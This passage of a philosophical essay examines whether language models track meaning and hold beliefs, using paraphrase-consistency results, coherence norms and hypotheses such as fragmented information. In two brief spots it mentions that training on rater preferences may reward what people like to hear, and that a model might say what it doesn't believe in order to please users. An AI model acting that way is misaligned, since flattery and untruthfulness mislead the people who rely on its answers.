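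For degrees of belief, the case for consistency rests on an argument about accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. A common penalty for inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between each degree of belief and the truth, counted as 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "*Seinfeld* premiered on NBC" and 0.5 to "NBC first aired *Seinfeld*". If both are true, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Giving 0.7 to both would reduce it to 0.18. If both are false, the same change would reduce the penalty from 1.06 to 0.98. The penalty is lower either way, so accuracy is a reason for a model to treat paraphrases alike, whether or not it can identify the right answer.

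On this view, the fill-in-the-blank tests found no irrationality in BERT, because the norm of coherence did not apply to it. The norm does apply to models trained to be truthful, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that an inconsistent answer from such a model could reflect either a failure of coherence or successful learning from incoherent text. Telling these apart requires control over the training data. They report that, in a related experiment with partly synthetic text, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the data.

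Human raters may also reward what they believe, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, or what they like to hear, instead of what is true. If training actually targets raters' preferences, it may leave a model only weakly aimed at truth.

### Meaning as a distribution of continuations

One theory of meaning for language models makes this sensitivity to wording part of meaning itself. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, identify the meaning of a text, for a given model, with the probabilities the model assigns to everything that could come next:

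$$M_x(y) = P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the text and $y$ is any continuation. To compare two texts, they sample continuations of both and check how probable each continuation is after either text. The method needs no special prompt or further training, and its similarity scores agree fairly well with people's judgements. The distributions can also help determine which of two sentences implies the other.

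Comparing the continuations of two sentences works as a measure of how similar their meanings are, because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations. But if two sentences mean the same thing only when their continuations are identical, meaning becomes extremely fine-grained. Even a formal and a casual version of one question would differ in meaning, because they have different continuations.

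The definition also makes the argument from inconsistency impossible to state. If a model answers two questions with different probabilities, the questions have different continuations, so by definition they don't have the same meaning for that model. Premise 3 then rules out premise 1. Under this definition no model could be inconsistent, which is a reason to reject it for this purpose.

One repair is to group continuations by the answer they express, so that "NBC", "It was NBC" and "On NBC, in 1989" count together. Two questions would then match if the model gave each answer the same total probability in both cases. But the evaluator has to decide which continuations express the same answer, and the distribution doesn't settle that. The theory can measure how differently a model treats two inputs, but whether the model should treat them alike has to be decided on other grounds.

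### Coherence as a condition for belief

Whether a model tracks meaning is closely related to whether it has beliefs, since a belief is about what a sentence says, whatever its wording. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. Coherence includes agreement across paraphrases, so a model should have the same degree of belief in "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup."

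Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. Theories of rational belief require it, a measurement should not depend on small changes in how researchers make it, and without coherence the model would not take the world to be any one way. They read the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis as holding that nothing can have beliefs without some coherence. They themselves ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

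The coherence requirement applies to the representation researchers extract from the model, not to the model's answers. A model could have a coherent representation and still answer paraphrases differently because other things influence what it writes. It would then fail the use requirement. Inconsistent answers alone therefore can't show which requirement a model fails.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) also treated belief as a matter of degree and measured it from models' answers. Their models had about 100 million parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Agreement across paraphrases was 69.5% on one set of factual questions and 25.8% on another. On the first set, agreement was 91.8% when the original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong.

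Another result, from Hase and colleagues, is less dramatic than it looks. They used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model accepted the claim about vertebrates, it answered the claim about brains correctly 85.6% of the time. When it got the claim about brains wrong, it rejected the claim about vertebrates only 16.5% of the time, although the contrapositive requires it to do so.

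The 85.6% score on the original implication and the 16.5% score on its contrapositive are based on the same contradictions. If a model accepts the vertebrate claim in 1,000 pairs, it gets the brain claim wrong in 144 of them. Those 144 pairs also fail the contrapositive test, and they make up 83.5% of the about 172 pairs with a wrong answer about brains. The contrapositive score is much lower because it is calculated from 172 pairs instead of 1,000. The difference between the scores is therefore no evidence that contraposition was harder for these models.

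Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a model's beliefs by its answers alone. They asked models about a general claim, a linking claim and a conclusion, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepted the first two counted as coherent if it also accepted the conclusion. A program that always answers "yes" would score perfectly, so the coherence scores mean little without the accuracy scores the paper also reports. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were about equally accurate and coherent. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that the norm of coherence may apply to only one of these versions, the difference did not show in the models' answers on this test.

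Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and compute

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent and $ds(p)$ the total probability of replies that dissent. If these are 0.3 and 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the degree of belief is 0.6. The definition doesn't force a model to be coherent, so its degrees of belief in a claim and its negation may add up to more or less than 1.

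But the question has to express $p$ in particular words. If two paraphrases get different probabilities of assent, the formula gives two degrees of belief in one claim. It therefore measures attitudes to sentences, unless someone chooses a standard wording or averages over many wordings. This adds to an objection by Keeling and Street, summarized by Millière and Buckner, that there is no reliable way to get from the probabilities of words to degrees of belief in the claims those words express.

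Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A disposition that disappears when a question changes slightly is a poor candidate for a belief in this sense.

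Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session with a model might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. Neither reply fits ordinary paraphrases well. Separate agents make sense for a session about chess and another about poetry, but positing an agent that exists only for one wording of a question explains nothing about the next answer. A wish to please could explain why models agree with leading questions, but not why they answer neutral paraphrases differently. They leave the question open and call for more research on stability.

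### Five hypotheses

The argument from inconsistency offers only two options, that a model tracks meaning or that it doesn't. At least five accounts of what models respond to are available:

- **Wording only.** Answers depend on which words occur together in training text and on how familiar the wording is.
- **Truth conditions with unreliable access.** Equivalent sentences have the same content for the model, but it sometimes fails to retrieve what it knows.
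- **Hyperintensional content.** The model assigns different contents to some sentences that are true in all the same situations.
- **Divided information.** The model's information is in separate fragments, and different prompts reach different ones.
- **No single grain.** The model draws finer distinctions than truth conditions in some tasks and coarser ones in others.

The idea of divided information comes from work on human belief. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis explained that different ones guided him on different occasions and that he had never put them together. Stalnaker developed a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984), holding that deduction can consist in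 combining separate bodies of information. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, describe a person's information with a table that lists what is available for each purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt" but see at once that "dreamt" is one.

The table gives the predictions. They are inferences from each hypothesis, not claims by its defenders.

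| Hypothesis | Alterations that cause flips | Direction of flips | Effect of negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Any that make the text unfamiliar or suggest other words | Both, with more losses when the new wording is rarer | Small, because most words stay the same |
| Unreliable access | All kinds about equally, mainly on facts the model barely knows | Both | The answer reverses whenever the model retrieves the fact |
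| Hyperintensional content | Logical rewrites and new names, but not close synonyms | Mostly from right to wrong, where the rewrite requires an extra inference | The answer reverses |
| Divided information | Those that lead to another fragment, with related questions changing together | Both | The answer reverses if both versions reach the same fragment |
| No single grain | Different for each model and task | Varies | The model may ignore it even if paraphrases cause flips |

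The **wording only** hypothesis explains the early results best. BERT-large completed "Birds cannot" with "fly", and adding "Talk?" before the sentence changed its answer to "talk". But every answer a model gives depends on the wording, so the hypothesis explains little unless it specifies which features of the wording matter. If those features are shared words and familiarity, newer results count against the hypothesis. Four of the five models tested on CRTBench got every De Morgan rewrite right, although such rewrites replace "and" with "or" and move the negations. Wu and colleagues' small left-to-right model learned from text alone to evaluate new sentences in an artificial language, so text can also teach more than which words go together.

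The **unreliable access** hypothesis fits much of the evidence on factual paraphrases. Paraphrasing flips answers in both directions, and the flips often cancel out. BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once, and Hase and colleagues' models were far more consistent when their original answer was correct. Negation is the main problem for this hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Luna often answered as if "not" were absent from questions about facts it had evidently retrieved, and models did so more often when they had been more confident of the original answer.

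**Hyperintensional content** could explain why GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on contrapositives than on light rewordings. It could also explain why unfamiliar names changed more of Pythia-12B's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but that model's difficulty in telling which names matched could explain this too.

Negation is a deeper problem because fine-grained content can't explain why a model treats "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly" alike. A finer grain, by definition, keeps every distinction that a coarser grain makes. The two sentences differ in their truth conditions, so they must also differ in any finer content. A defender could reply that the model distinguishes the sentences but fails to use the difference in its answer, which the probe results allow. The explanation would then be the failure to use the difference, rather than the grain of the content.

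**Divided information** fits the reversal curse unusually well. It would explain why models could reverse a new fact only when it was in the prompt, where all the information is available together. It also fits the finding that contradictions between related questions were about twice as common under different instructions. But the fragments can't be completely separate, because facts learned under one name were partly available under others.

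This hypothesis explains much less about tests of logic. CRTBench puts the rule and the relevant fact in the same prompt, so a model's failure can't be explained by one of them being stored in another fragment. The hypothesis also predicts nothing if every wording can have its own fragment, because it would then fit any pattern of answers. To make predictions, it needs far fewer fragments than prompts. Researchers could test this by using half of a model's answers to find which wordings succeed and fail together, then predicting the other half.

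Overall, the evidence suggests that language models have no single grain of meaning. In the substitution test, BERT-large's answer changed after a swap that preserves truth conditions ("originally aired on" for "premiered on") but stayed the same after one that doesn't ("cannot" for "can"), so its grain was neither consistently finer nor consistently coarser than intension. Newer models show a similar mixture. GPT-5.4, for example, handled De Morgan's laws far better than nested negation.

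Research on the internal workings of models suggests how such a mixture could arise. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Its activations encode the state of the board, but it seems to compute that state with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. They also cite evidence that a language model can have a general mechanism for syllogisms, which its knowledge about the world overrides when the two conflict. We would have no reason to expect a system built this way to draw equally fine distinctions everywhere.

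This hypothesis is a weak explanation, however, because it is compatible with almost any result. It becomes informative only when combined with the others. Judging by these tests, the most plausible combination is that unreliable and partly divided access causes many of the flips on factual questions, while failures to apply an operation such as "not" cause many of the errors on negated and logical questions. Neither explanation requires the model to have unusually fine-grained contents.

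### Fine-grained content or failed inference?

Contrapositives are the hardest case to interpret. A model may accept "If the alarm is on, the door is locked" but fail to accept "If the door is unlocked, the alarm is off." This may be because it assigns the two sentences different meanings, or because it makes a mistake when reasoning backwards from the door to the alarm.

These explanations are less opposed than they seem. If the alarm is on and either rule holds, the door is locked. A model that answers otherwise is wrong, even if it represents the two rules as having different contents. Fine-grained content can explain why the model needed an inference to get from one rule to the other, but only a failed inference can explain the wrong answer. To find evidence of fine-grained content, researchers have to ask questions whose correct answers may depend on a sentence's content as well as its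 truth.

A test could first separate the form of the rule from the direction of the reasoning. Using words such as "unlocked" and "off" avoids adding "not" to one version.

| Rule | Fact | Question | Correct answer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the alarm is on, the door is locked | The alarm is on | Is the door locked? | Yes | Forward |
| If the alarm is on, the door is locked | The door is unlocked | Is the alarm on? | No | Backward |
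| If the door is unlocked, the alarm is off | The door is unlocked | Is the alarm on? | No | Forward |
| If the door is unlocked, the alarm is off | The alarm is on | Is the door locked? | Yes | Backward |

If the model has trouble reasoning backward, it will do worse on both backward questions, whichever rule it is given. If it has trouble with the rewritten rule itself, it will do worse on both questions that use that rule. CRTBench's printed example compares only the first and last lines of the table, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

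Two more questions would test content. One asks whether the rewritten rule must be true if the original is. The other describes someone who said only that the door is locked if the alarm is on, and asks whether she said that the alarm is off if the door is unlocked. The three main outcomes would be:

| Explanation | Forward and backward questions | Must the other rule be true? | Did she say the other rule? |
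|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse content, sound inference | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Fine content, sound inference | Correct | Yes | No |
| Failed inference | Errors on backward questions | Often no | Uninformative |

The question about what she said also needs a control with a close paraphrase, such as "The door is locked whenever the alarm is on". A model that also answers no to this paraphrase may be applying a test of exact wording. People should answer the same questions, since they may disagree about what counts as saying something. With 200 invented rules, each of the four accuracy rates would have a margin of error of about five points if accuracy were near 85%. Repeated runs would show how much of any difference was noise.

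The existing evidence favours failed inference for at least one model, GPT-5.4-mini, because high reasoning effort removed most of its errors on contrapositives. More reasoning gives a model more chances to complete a backward step, but it is less obvious why more reasoning would change what the rule means. Still, the result doesn't show whether the two rules had the same content for the model before it began to reason.
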